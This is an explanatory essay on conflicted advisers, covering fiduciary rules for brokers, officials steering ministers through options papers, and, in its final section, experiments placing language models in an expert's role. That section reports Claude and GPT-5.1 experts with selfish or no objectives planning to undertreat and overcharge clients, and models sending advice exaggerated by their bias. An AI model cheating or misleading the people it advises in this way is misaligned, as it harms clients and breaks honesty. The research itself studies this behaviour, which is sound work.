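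In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, quarterly sales of all variable annuities fell by 19 percent between early 2015 and early 2016, from $32 billion to $26 billion, while sales of those with high expenses fell by 52 percent. These declines came before the department issued the final rule, a year after proposing it. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

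Something else could have reduced annuity sales that year, but a general slump wouldn't explain why sales of the expensive products fell so much more. Egan and colleagues also found that sales became more sensitive to expenses, and they estimate, under conservative assumptions, that investors were better off.

Opponents of fiduciary rules say that they mainly make advice more costly to provide, so fewer people get any. Researchers can test this claim because common law holds brokers to a fiduciary duty in only some states. At one large financial company, brokers under the duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities, whose returns depend on a market index. The variable annuities they sold had lower fees, higher returns and a wider choice of investments. The duty seems to have changed the advice itself, not only the cost of giving it.

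A duty of loyalty might not change the mind of a sincere adviser, who thinks he is already serving his client. The annuity market suggests that it can still help his client indirectly. After the 2015 proposal, insurers offered relatively more low-expense products, so even brokers whose opinions had not changed had more of them to sell.

### The American rule in 2026

The Department of Labor tried again in 2024 with a rule that would have covered one-time advice on moving savings out of an employer's pension plan. Such a move, called a rollover, can involve most of a person's savings. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule in July 2024, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2026. Antonakakis (2026) recounts in *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect* that the government had stopped defending the rule by then.

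On 18 March 2026 the US Department of Labor (2026) restored its 1975 test for who is a fiduciary. An adviser now qualifies only if he makes recommendations about investments, does so regularly, has an understanding with the client that his advice will be a primary basis for her decisions, and tailors it to her needs. National Law Review's *Back to the Future* concludes that one-time advice on a rollover will typically not meet this test.

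The department argued that the 2024 rule wrongly imposed the duty on brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust and confidence with the client. The distinction is reasonable in law, but a client can rely heavily on an adviser she meets only once, and she may have less chance to find out whether his advice was right.

Advisers who meet the test and use the 2020 exemption to take commissions must still check that a rollover is in the client's best interest and disclose to her in writing the reasons, the fees and any material conflicts. Brokers who don't meet the test are still subject to the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, and insurance agents to state rules, according to The Daily Upside's *Bye-Bye, Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule. Here’s What Comes Next*. In March 2026 the Department of Labor said it had no current plans to replace the Biden-era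 rule.

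## How do officials steer ministers through the options they present?

A civil servant earns no commission on the policy he recommends, but he can still want something different from the minister he advises. He may believe in a programme he has worked on for ten years, or want a bigger budget for his department. The minister keeps the right to decide, and often does so from an options paper, in which officials set out possible courses of action with the advantages and risks of each, and usually recommend one.

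Officials can influence a minister's choice through the document that sets out her options, even if every sentence in it is true. According to Bach's research review *Bureaucracies and policy ideas* (2021), officials may have a lot of freedom to define problems and work out alternatives, but they have to anticipate what politicians will accept.

### What officials can do with a list of options

Suppose a health minister has to decide what to do about an ageing hospital, and her officials want to replace it. They could leave out the option of renovating it one wing at a time, and if she has never heard of that option, she won't know to ask about it.

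They could also add options that they expect her to reject, such as closing the hospital or building two new ones. Henry Kissinger, who advised President Nixon on national security, complained about this practice in his memoirs. In *Crisis and Confrontation*, an extract in *Time*, he writes that a department forced to offer options will typically present "two absurd alternatives as straw men" on either side of the one it prefers. A decision maker who knew nothing could therefore satisfy his departments by always picking the second of three options.

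Officials can also steer the minister through wording, arithmetic and timing. They can write that renovation would keep 300 of the hospital's 400 beds, or that it would lose 100. They can compare the cost of 30 years of repairs to the old building with the cost of constructing the new one, and leave out the repairs the new one will need. They can also send the paper the day before the builder's offer expires, so the minister has no time to ask for anything else.

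Whether a minister can turn down officials' proposals depends largely on what happens if she rejects every option. Suppose she is deciding how to replace an old hospital. If it can stay open for years, she can safely turn down a proposal she dislikes. But if its safety certificate runs out in December, rejecting every option would leave her with no hospital, so she may accept a much more expensive building than she wanted.

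### Take it or leave it

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power an "agenda setter" gains by deciding which options others may choose from. Their main example is the American school official who puts a budget to local voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, such as zero or last year's amount.

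The same reasoning applies to a minister who can only accept or reject a proposal. Suppose she wants to spend 5 million euros on a programme, the official wants 9 million, and current spending is 2 million. She judges any sum by how far it is from 5 million. Current spending is 3 million below that, so she will accept anything up to 8 million, which is 3 million above it. The official therefore proposes 8 million. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people who are indifferent say yes, but if she rejected 8 million he could propose 7.9 million instead.) The minister ends up no better off than before, while the official gets within 1 million of the sum he wanted.

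If current spending were 0, she would accept anything up to 10, so he could ask for 9 and get it.

| Current spending | What the minister would accept | What the official proposes | How far the outcome is from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | Only 5 | Nothing | 0 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | Nothing | 2 |

When spending is already 7, the official proposes no change, because the minister would only agree to a cut. When spending is below 5, the official gains more the worse that level is for the minister.

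The minister in this model knows exactly what each sum would buy, but she can't choose 5 because nobody has offered it to her. The engineer, by contrast, influenced the mayor's decision about her bridge because he knew the right sum and she didn't. The official doesn't have to be selfish. Romer and Rosenthal point out, for example, that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more spending on schools is good for the community.

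The model also produces a result that Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". Suppose the official may spend 4 million without asking. The minister's fallback is 4 million, and the most he can get by asking for more is 6 million. If he needs her approval for every euro, her fallback is 0 and he gets 9 million. The stricter rule leaves spending 4 million above what she wants, compared with 1 million under the looser rule. By the same logic, a government that makes each department justify its whole budget from zero every year could strengthen its officials, if the only alternative to their proposal is no service at all.

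Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the theory in Oregon. The state set each school district's fallback by taking a base figure from 1916 and raising it 6 percent a year. School officials couldn't change the fallback, and it varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with schools' current needs. If the theory is right, districts with a low fallback should approve larger budgets than similar districts with a higher one.

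A minister is in a better position than those voters because she can send the paper back and ask for an option that costs 5. Officials have this power over her only if she is short of time, doesn't know that an option costing 5 is possible, or has nobody else to ask.

### When only the official knows the cost

William Niskanen described a second source of power in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. In his model, the head of a government bureau wants the largest budget he can get, and only he knows what the bureau's services cost to produce. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) sets out the model in detail before criticising it.

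In an example with invented numbers, a legislature values *Q* units of a service at 20*Q* − *Q*², and the service costs 4*Q* + *Q*² to produce. The best amount is 4 units, which are worth 64 and cost 32, so the public gains 32. But the official may choose any amount, as long as the legislature thinks it is worth the price and he can deliver it. He chooses 8 units, which are worth 96 and cost 96, so the public gains nothing.

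The official can do even better if production is cheap. If the cost were only 2*Q* + 0.5*Q*², he would ask for 100, the most the legislature would pay for any level of output. He would deliver 10 units at a cost of 70 and spend the other 30 on things like unnecessary staff. The legislature wouldn't notice, because it doesn't know the true cost.

Niskanen's model became very influential among people who blamed officials for the growth of government. Miller and Moe thought it gave officials too much power. In the model, the legislature tells the official the most it would pay for each amount of a service and then lets him pick the amount. No sensible buyer does this, and real legislatures make the final decision themselves. Niskanen argued in the model's defence that legislators who like a service tend to sit on the committee that oversees it, and that this committee gives the full legislature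 a choice between a large budget and none. Miller and Moe replied that the committee then sets the agenda, so it is unclear why officials should be blamed. They also cited studies of budgeting in which the committees that control the money were rather frugal.

When Miller and Moe added bargaining between the official and the committee to Niskanen's model, the service was no longer always too large, even though the official still wanted the biggest possible budget. The result depended mainly on how the legislature organised itself and supervised the bureau. Niskanen's remedies, private contractors and competition between suppliers, didn't necessarily help. One practical lesson for ministers is to ask what each option costs before telling officials how much they are willing to spend.

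Miller and Cheryl Eavey also tested agenda power in laboratory experiments published in 1984. Agenda setters could not impose the outcome they liked best and had to bargain with the people voting on it. This makes sense if people resent an offer that leaves them barely better off. In the model, a minister accepts 7.9 because it is slightly better than 2, but a real minister might refuse because she can see what the official is doing.

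*Stacking the Deck* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1987) considers how a superior can respond when officials design the options to favour the programme they want. In the first model, the official cares only about the kind of programme, and the superior controls him by rejecting poor proposals and listening to other specialists. In the second, the official cares only about his budget, and the superior can improve his search for options by setting up rewards in advance. In the third, the official cares about both, and the superior uses both methods.

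As with financial advisers, the right response to an official who steers a minister depends on the official's motive. Financial incentives may not change the mind of an official who is devoted to one kind of programme, so the minister needs to hear from someone who disagrees with that official.

### What officials and politicians do

Steering is hard to measure because officials who do it have good reason to deny it, and ministers may not want to admit how much they rely on their officials. It is also hard to tell who is influencing whom. If a minister always accepts the recommended option, her officials may be steering her or recommending what they know she wants.

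In *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021) reported experiments with officials and politicians in five political systems. They reasoned that officials can steer politicians through information only if officials are willing to do so, politicians rely on the information, and the way officials present it affects what politicians want.

To find out whether officials were willing, they used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing that they have done so. One group of officials sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list with one sensitive statement added. Each person says only how many statements he agrees with. If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 percent of the second group must have agreed with the sensitive one, but nobody could tell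 which of them did. (These numbers are invented.)

To test the second condition, Blom-Hansen and colleagues gave politicians an online board of information from different sources and recorded which pieces the politicians chose to look at. The researchers concede that this is somewhat unlike a real decision. To test the third condition, they varied how they presented the information.

Researchers found support for three conditions that allow officials to steer ministers: officials were generally willing to use information to influence decisions, politicians relied on what officials told them, and the way information was presented affected politicians' preferences. These findings show that officials can steer ministers, but not how often they do so in office, where a minister may also hear from her party, journalists and lobbyists.

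*Shaping Political Preferences* (Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,205 Danish local politicians received varying amounts of information about costs. The sender was the same for everyone, so differences in the sender's power couldn't explain the results. Cost information sometimes affected the politicians' preferences more than their party or committee did. A sensible politician should change her mind when she learns that a policy is expensive, so this effect isn't in itself a sign of manipulation. But it means that an official who decides which costs to mention can have more influence on her than her party does.

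Some influence of this kind may be good for voters. *The unelected hand?* (2026) presents a model in which politicians may pander, choosing what voters think is right over what they themselves know to be better. In the model, good politicians lose their reason to pander when officials have a significant influence on policy, but too much influence lets bad officials do more harm, so voters can do best when officials have a moderate amount.

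### Officials who misread the evidence

An official can also mislead a minister because he has misunderstood the evidence himself. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. In one experiment, staff judged which of two opposite conclusions a table of results supported. About a fifth of them saw a table about a skin cream. The others saw the same numbers labelled as data on minimum wages and the incomes of the poor.

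The researchers chose the numbers so that a hasty reader would get the answer wrong. In an invented example of the same kind, poor people's incomes rose in 150 of the 200 districts that increased the minimum wage, and in 85 of the 100 that didn't. Incomes therefore rose in 75 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second, which suggests that the increase did harm. A hasty reader might compare 150 rises with 50 falls, or 150 with 85, and conclude that it helped.

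Staff answered the skin cream question correctly 65 percent of the time but the minimum wage question only 45 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the data showed that higher minimum wages reduced poor people's incomes, staff who most strongly favoured equal incomes were about 6 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those with neutral views. When the data showed that incomes rose, staff with the strongest opposing views were about 7 points less likely to answer correctly than the neutral group. Political views had no such effect on answers about the skin cream.

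These effects are too small to account for the whole 20-point gap, since even moving from one end of the political scale to the other changed accuracy by only about 13 or 14 points. The minimum wage question may also have been harder, because the text was longer and described a less familiar kind of study. Staff with economics degrees did better on both questions, but the gap between the two questions was not reliably smaller for them or for staff who worked on poverty.

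The second experiment tested the effect of wording. Staff imagined a disease that would infect 12,000 people and chose between two treatments. One would save 4,000 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. Only 22 percent chose the gamble. Other staff read that the first treatment would let 8,000 people die and that the second had a one in three chance that nobody would die. In this group, 65 percent chose the gamble.

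The two versions weren't quite equivalent, because the first didn't say that people who weren't saved would die. Banuri and colleagues argue that this should have made the gamble more attractive in the first version, so it can't explain why so few people chose it. The staff were about as sensitive to the wording as the students in the original experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. An official who reacts this way can pass a slanted choice on to his minister without knowing that the wording has affected him.

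### The air strike on Cuba

In October 1962 President Kennedy had to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Blom-Hansen and colleagues, drawing on Graham Allison's 1971 study of the crisis, write that Kennedy preferred a limited air strike. The Air Force told him that a limited strike was impossible and that he would have to order a massive attack. He chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union backed down. Civilian experts later found that the limited strike would have been feasible.

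The officers would have given the same advice whether they wanted a massive attack or honestly doubted that a small one would destroy the missiles. If they did want a massive attack, they failed to get it, because Kennedy had other options. An official who removes the minister's favourite option can't be sure that she will then choose the one he prefers.

Because of the wrong advice, the president made one of the most important decisions of the Cold War without knowing that the option he liked best was available. The blockade he chose instead worked, so the advice may have done no harm and may even have prevented a war.

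### The options on the Post Office litigation

The government-owned British Post Office accused many of the people who ran its branches of theft and false accounting because its computer system, Horizon, showed shortfalls. A group of 555 of these sub-postmasters sued, and in March 2019 a judge ruled in their favour in the first of several judgments. Between then and a parliamentary hearing on 25 June, officials at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) drew up a list of what ministers could do about the litigation.

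BEIS's *Options for Ministers to consider* contains 11 options, with the advantages and risks of each. The table shows six of them.

| Option | Risks the officials listed |
|---|---|
| Have the Post Office plan a settlement and a compensation fund | None |
| Ask the chair of the department's audit committee to review the Post Office's legal strategy | None |
| Agree clear rules on what the Post Office must tell ministers | None |
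| Put a government lawyer on the Post Office's litigation subcommittee | The lawyer might count as a "shadow director" if he gave instructions |
| Replace the chair or the board | Disruption to the business, loss of a well-regarded chair, a low risk of legal challenge |
| Share responsibility for the litigation with the Post Office | Damaged relations, political pressure for a generous settlement, a higher payout, doubts about whether it was legal or feasible |

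The officials listed the risks as "None" for three options, all of which left the Post Office in charge of the case. These options very likely had risks too. The officials warned that if ministers pressed for an early settlement, the news could leak and weaken the Post Office's position in negotiations, but plans for a compensation fund could have leaked in the same way. The Post Office would also have been designing compensation for people it was still fighting in court. A minister who reads "None" can't tell whether an option is safe or whether nobody has thought hard about its risks.

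Some of the differences are reasonable, since dismissing a board is riskier than commissioning a review. The list also doesn't fit Kissinger's description of two absurd options around a sensible one. The first option was to challenge the board and push for an early settlement, and officials told ministers that this carried little risk of making them shadow directors (people legally treated as directors because the board follows their instructions). The officials may simply have listed the risks that departments usually worry about, such as leaks, legal liability and political blame.

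Still, the options were narrow. None called for an independent check of Horizon itself or an independent review of past convictions. The officials may have thought a check of Horizon was unnecessary because the court was already examining the system. They also didn't estimate what any option would cost, although several of the risks they listed were about higher payouts.

Another version of the list, with nine options, shows how much depends on the drafting. In it, BEIS describes the most drastic option as taking over the litigation, while the 11-option version refers to shared responsibility. The nine-option version says that the Post Office would have "no incentive to cooperate", and the other says "limited incentive". Only the nine-option version warns that replacing the board or management could lead to criticism of ministers for having appointed them, although both mention that ministers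 had made many of the appointments.

Evidence to the public inquiry suggests that ministers had a more basic problem than how their options were worded. BBC News' *Ex-Post Office minister says she felt utter shame over scandal* reports that Kelly Tolhurst, the minister responsible for the Post Office at the time, said it had initially reassured her that Horizon was robust and that the Post Office had a good chance of winning in court. Ken McCall, a former director of the Post Office, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the board would have benefited from a member with legal expertise during the litigation. A member of the team that looked after the government's shareholding told the inquiry that his or her first briefing on the case was an oral one from a predecessor.

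If a minister's advisers depend on the Post Office for information, she depends on it too, however carefully they write the options. They could give her their honest opinion and still pass on its mistakes.

### A duty to tell the minister everything

British civil servants have a duty not to steer ministers by withholding information. Robert Armstrong, then head of the civil service, set out this duty in a 1987 memorandum that appears in Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament. Officials must give a minister all the relevant information they have and honest, impartial advice, whether or not she will like it. They breach their duty if they deliberately withhold relevant information, give her anything other than their best advice, or delay a decision because they disagree with it. Ministers must give that advice fair consideration.

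This rules out some of the methods available to the health minister's officials, such as hiding the renovation option or deliberately sending the paper late. But it is hard to enforce, because ministers can't complain about omissions they don't know about. It also has little effect on an official who leaves out an option because he sincerely thinks it is unrealistic, since officials can't correct a bias they don't know they have. The British staff in Banuri and colleagues' survey worked under a civil service code that requires honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and they still misread the minimum wage data.

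### Minimum shortlists

A government can also require officials to show more options. Under British Treasury guidance, a shortlist should normally have at least four: the preferred option, carrying on as before, doing the minimum that would meet the objective, and at least one other option that could work. Officials should first draw up a longer list and explain how they narrowed it down.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) checks the range of options departments consider when they propose new regulations. It doesn't comment on the minister's choice, but it can declare an assessment unfit for purpose if the range is too narrow. RPC's *Options* (2020) describes a consultation on the minimum age for playing the National Lottery in which the department appeared to offer only two options. Both were regulations, and they differed only in how much they covered.

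In another case, the department wanted a mandatory safety code for small fishing boats and compared it with a voluntary one. In the first draft, officials estimated almost the same costs for both but listed no benefits for the voluntary code, so it was bound to look worse. They later corrected this by assuming that few boat owners would follow a voluntary code, which lowered both its costs and its benefits. The department still preferred the mandatory code, even though its estimated costs were about 3.5 times its benefits, and justified it as a way to reduce the danger to crews to a tolerable level.

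Consulting outsiders can change the decision. The transport department proposed banning tyres more than ten years old from the front axles of heavy vehicles. After businesses and others responded, it raised its estimate of the annual cost to business from £0.6 million to £5 million and switched to a different option.

The RPC chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often its checks improve a decision. Officials can also easily meet a minimum number of options by including weak ones, so somebody has to check whether the alternatives could work. Banuri and colleagues note that officials are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and hiding questionable assumptions in footnotes and appendices.

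### Letting advisers argue

The minister can also get what she wants by taking proposals from officials who disagree with one another, even if none of them shares her aims. In the budget example, she wants 5, current spending is 2, and the first official proposes 8. If a second official who wants to spend only 1 may also make a proposal, he can offer 3, which she prefers because it is closer to 5. The first official then has to propose less than 7, the second has to offer more than 3, and so on until both propose about 5.

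In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system he called multiple advocacy. Advisers with different views argue in front of the president, who then decides. For this to work, the advisers need comparable staff, information and access to the president, and enough time to argue. Somebody must also run the process without taking sides, and bring in another adviser if an important view has no defender.

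Four years earlier, Kissinger had designed a system with some of the same features for the National Security Council (NSC), where the president discusses foreign policy with his senior advisers. President Johnson made the main decisions at Tuesday lunches without a formal agenda, where nobody made sure that the group had considered all the alternatives. Kissinger (1968), in *Memorandum on a New NSC System*, recommended that papers for the council present a wide range of feasible options and the views of all the agencies concerned. A group of senior officials from these agencies would check each paper's facts and make sure it included every relevant alternative. They would define the choices clearly rather than settle on a compromise that hid them from the president.

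Nixon approved the plan, under which Kissinger himself would chair the group that checked the papers and would set the council's agenda in consultation with the Secretary of State. This made it harder for a department to control the president's options and easier for Kissinger to do so. George wanted the person in that position to be neutral, which is difficult for an adviser with strong views.

Most of the evidence on multiple advocacy comes from case studies of presidential decisions, which can't show what a president would have decided after hearing fewer views. Banuri and colleagues tested a much simpler form of discussion with 81 British development officials at a staff retreat. The officials answered the questions about minimum wages and the disease individually in the morning, and again in pairs in the afternoon. Pairs were 12 percent more accurate on the minimum wage question, although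 some of the improvement may have come from seeing it a second time.

Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording in the disease question. Banuri and colleagues suggest this is because the question has no right answer that one partner could point out to the other. The two members of each pair had also read the same version, so neither brought the other wording to the discussion. A minister whose advisers have all worked from the same options paper has a similar problem, and she may learn more by asking two of them to write separate papers before they meet.

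## Are language models honest when placed in the expert's role?

An official may steer his minister because he wants a bigger budget or believes in a programme. A language model has no budget to protect, but it can act for someone who profits from bad advice, so economists have begun to put models in the expert's role in the games they use to study people.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used the market that Dulleck and colleagues designed for their students. Four experts again competed for four clients, with the same costs and prizes, but each market lasted only one round and an expert without clients earned nothing. The model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. It read the rules, answered comprehension questions, posted its prices and decided how to treat each client.

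The instructions told the model expert to maximise its own payoff, to maximise the combined payoff of itself and the client, or to care only about fairness between the two. In a fourth condition, the instructions gave it no objective.

### Models serving models

Erlei also simulated markets in which models played both the experts and the clients, 40 for each combination of rules and objectives. In every market without liability, all four clients declined to trade. The experts' prices were mostly too high, and the clients expected to be cheated. For example, under verifiability, experts who aimed for the highest total payoff posted prices of 4 and 8 and treated clients honestly, so a client would have gained 4 on average. But the model clients assumed that these experts would supply the cheap remedy to everyone, which would have reduced that gain to 1.

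This suspicion was often justified. Experts with a selfish objective, or with none, planned to cheat whenever the rules allowed it. Without rules, aiming for fairness or for the highest total payoff made experts mostly honest, but neither objective worked under every set of rules. Under verifiability, experts who cared about fairness still undertreated half of the clients with big problems. Under liability, experts who aimed for the highest total payoff overcharged 92 percent of the time, which doesn't reduce the total.

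With liability, every client traded and the market produced the largest possible gain. Selfish experts and their clients each got half of it. Clients of the experts who maximised the total gain got only 36 percent, because those experts posted a higher price and almost always charged it.

### Models serving people

For comparison, Erlei recruited about 300 people online to play the expert and about 300 to play the client. Only 15 to 20 percent of the experts overcharged, and about 30 percent planned to cheat at least one of their four clients in some way. That is a high standard of honesty compared with the students in the 2011 experiment. When clients could choose among experts, the students undertreated 73 percent of the time and overcharged 79 percent of the time, according to figures that Erlei and Meub reproduce. The students played for 16 rounds, which may have given them time to learn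 how profitable cheating was.

Claude then served human clients, under instructions to maximise the payoff of a human player who would receive Claude's earnings. The clients knew they were dealing with a model. The table shows the total earnings of four clients and four experts. If all four clients stay away, they earn a total of 6.4.

| Experts and clients | Rules | Clients who traded (percent) | Clients' earnings | Experts' earnings |
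|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and models | None | 0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| | Verifiability | 0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| | Liability | 100 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| People and people | None | 66 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| | Verifiability | 66 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| | Liability | 78 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Models and people | None | 44 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| | Verifiability | About 51 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| | Liability | 78 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Without rules, fewer people visited a model than a human expert, even though the model was cheaper. It posted prices of 3 and 5, while the most popular human price list was 4 and 8. The model gave every client the cheap remedy and charged 5 for it, so clients who visited broke even on average, while those who stayed home were better off with 1.6.

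In another version, the instructions included 300 examples of how clients had chosen among human experts. With these examples, Claude changed its prices under verifiability from 4 and 7 to 4 and 8. This made the markups equal, which signals honesty, and 67 percent of clients came, the same share as visited human experts. But Claude still gave all of them the cheap remedy, including those who needed the costly one, although both remedies earned it the same profit.

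Liability removed the difference in trust but not in earnings. The model charged everyone 8, so experts earned more than twice as much as in the human market and clients earned less. Experts therefore have a financial reason to use the model under any of the three sets of rules.

### Letting the expert choose the objective

Erlei next let human experts decide whether to let Claude set their prices and choose their treatments, and a large majority did. When they could also choose Claude's objective, the share who delegated rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The two most popular choices were the selfish objective and the highest total payoff, while about a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness. A small majority thus picked an objective that took account of the client.

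Another 610 people then played the clients. All of them could see which experts had delegated, but only some saw the model's objective. These were the results without rules, with earnings per person.

| Model's objective | Could clients see it? | Clients who traded (percent) | Share of the highest possible income (percent) | Client's earnings | Expert's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80 | 74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
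| Chosen by the expert | No | 66 | 52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 56 | 52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 70 | 51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts chose the model's objective and clients couldn't see it, 53 percent of clients went to a selfish model, which had the lowest prices. When clients could see the objective, only 11 percent did, and the share who went to a model that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent. Human experts who had not delegated to a model also lost clients, since they had no way to show their own objectives.

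Hiding the objective from clients reversed the experts' incentives. Experts earned most when every model was selfish and clients didn't know it, and those clients earned less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying away. Under verifiability, experts instead earned most when they chose the objective and clients could see it. With liability, disclosing the objective made no significant difference.

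Disclosure worked this well partly because it was always true. The experimenters showed clients the instruction the model had received, whereas a garage could advertise a considerate model while running a selfish one. Erlei expects clients to dismiss such claims unless regulators make them reliable. The experts also didn't know that clients might see the objective, so they had no reason to choose a considerate one to attract clients. If they had known, more of them would probably have chosen one, which would help clients as long as the model followed it.

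Even when honest, disclosure raised efficiency by only about 20 percentage points, compared with 35 for liability. It would be mainly useful in services such as medicine, where liability is hard to enforce.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

A single round gives clients no chance to learn from being cheated. Erlei and Meub therefore had copies of GPT-5.1, a newer model from OpenAI, play both roles in markets of one round and of 16 rounds. In the 16-round markets, each model could read a record of its own earlier choices and earnings. They left liability out of these markets because liability had already led every client to enter the one-round version.

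The single-round results were much like Claude's. Experts with a selfish objective or no objective planned to cheat, and without rules, clients came only to experts who maximised the total payoff and charged very little. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and clients came. In markets with selfish experts and no rules, almost nobody traded at first, but nearly everyone did from the fourth round onward. The experts still undertreated almost every client with a big problem.

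The clients accepted this because they looked at price levels and ignored markups. Suppose that under verifiability one expert posts prices of 3 and 5, and another posts 3 and 7, which gives him equal markups on the two remedies. The first expert loses 1 whenever he supplies the costly remedy, so if he is selfish he never will. A client who compares only prices still chooses him and gains 2 on average, when she could have gained 5 from the second expert if he was honest. An expert who wanted to show his honesty through equal markups would therefore lose his clients to a cheaper expert who cheats.

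GPT-5.1 clients also made this mistake in a single round. Under verifiability, they all chose experts who had no objective and charged 4 and 7, although these prices reward undertreatment and left clients with an average of 1. None chose the selfish experts, who charged 5 and 9, with equal markups. The selfish experts would have cheated them too.

Low prices give clients some protection. In the 16-round markets with verifiability, selfish experts' price for the cheap remedy fell to about 3. At that price, a client who always gets the cheap remedy still does slightly better than by staying away, but her big problems go unsolved. If every client traded and received the cheap remedy, the market would achieve 32 percent of the possible gain, and the markets with selfish experts achieved about 31 percent on average.

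### Why reputation and verifiability did so little

In half of the 16-round markets, each expert kept the same name throughout, so clients could avoid experts who had cheated them. This hardly changed the experts' behaviour. Without rules, experts with no objective planned to undertreat about 6 percentage points less often when clients could recognise them, and selfish experts still cheated almost every time.

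The effects on earnings look much larger, but they point in opposite directions. Clients of selfish experts earned 0.9 per round when they could recognise experts and 2.5 when they couldn't, while clients of experts with no objective earned 2.9 and 1.6. Erlei and Meub conclude that the effect of reputation depends on the circumstances, but an uneven mix of big and small problems may be a simpler explanation. The clients who earned 2.5 paid a little under 4 on average, and those with big problems always got the cheap remedy. If half of their problems had been small, as they were supposed to be, they would have earned only about 1 from trading. They could average 2.5 only if well over half were small, so the comparison is weak evidence about reputation.

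The same problem affects comparisons of total income with and without verifiability, so the experts' behaviour is more informative. When human clients could choose among experts in the 2011 experiment, verifiability reduced undertreatment from 73 to 53 percent, and to 36 percent if clients could also recognise experts. With verifiability, GPT-5.1 experts given a selfish objective or no objective undertreated at least 97 percent of the time, whether or not clients could recognise them.

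The objective mattered far more than either rule. Markets achieved about 83 percent of the possible gain when experts cared about fairness and 88 percent when they maximised the total. Experts who maximised the total often charged less than their remedies cost. Without rules, the four experts in a market together lost about 60 over the 16 rounds, which no business could sustain. The experts who cared about fairness rarely undertreated but often overtreated, perhaps to bring clients' gains down towards their own, as Dulleck and colleagues suspected some people of doing.

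Competition among these models also produced near-monopolies. An expert with any clients typically had about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human experiment. Identical clients who follow the same rule tend to pick the same expert.

### Models that only give advice

A model that gives advice without supplying the remedy is closer to the engineer who tells the mayor what a bridge repair should cost. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the engineer's position. They gave each model the correct number, between 0 and 1, and told it how far above that number its preferred client decision was. The model then sent a short message. The researchers set this gap, or bias, at five levels from 0 to 0.12 and collected more than 39,000 messages.

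In theory, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 can credibly say only whether the right number is in a low range or a high one. The models instead named the right number plus their bias, so when the right number was 0.50, a typical message was 0.62. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals the right number), messages at this bias scored 0.82 on average, while the most informative outcome possible in theory scores 0.18. Whether the instructions emphasised honesty or the model's own payoff made almost no difference.

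A client who knows the habit can subtract the bias and recover the truth. But if she takes 0.62 at face value, she does what the adviser wants. The messages are therefore informative but not literally true, and whether they mislead depends on the client. The study used a statistical program instead of human clients. The program learned from past messages what each number meant, so it automatically corrects for a constant exaggeration.

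For the same reason, the results don't show that the models were resisting a temptation to be vague. Vagueness hurts the adviser as well as the client, as it did the engineer, so the models had nothing to gain from it when the client could decode the exact truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also say that their results don't show what models would do if they could gain from being vague.

Some of the models were capable of being vague in the way the theory describes. When the instructions said how many ranges the theory predicts, the four models that reason step by step before answering named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The four reasoning models may have worked out the ranges or remembered a standard textbook formula. To find out, the researchers gave them an impossible number of ranges. Only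 Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, ignored the instruction and named a correct range instead, in 9 to 35 percent of its messages.

### Advisers trained by reward

These language models had not learned to advise by playing the game. An adviser that learns from its rewards might discover better ways to exploit a client. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies this with a much simpler program than a language model. The program keeps a running estimate of the reward for each combination of a right number and a message. It usually sends the message with the best estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The researchers compare it to a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts and learns from how they respond.

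If adviser and client want the same thing, the program learns to be informative even when it starts by sending messages at random. In simulations with 21 possible numbers, the client always got at least 98 percent of the benefit of full information, but never all of it. Because the adviser sometimes experiments, the client can't fully trust a message and reacts a little cautiously. The adviser may then learn to exaggerate to make up for her caution, until it sends the same message for several extreme numbers.

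If the adviser wants a higher number than the client does, its messages never settle into fixed meanings. Calvano and colleagues prove that the program can't settle on any of the outcomes Crawford and Sobel's theory allows, as long as the bias is not very small compared with the gaps between the numbers. In their simulations, the adviser used one or a few messages for all the high numbers. For each lower number, it learned to send the message for a higher one, the client adjusted, and the adviser moved up again.

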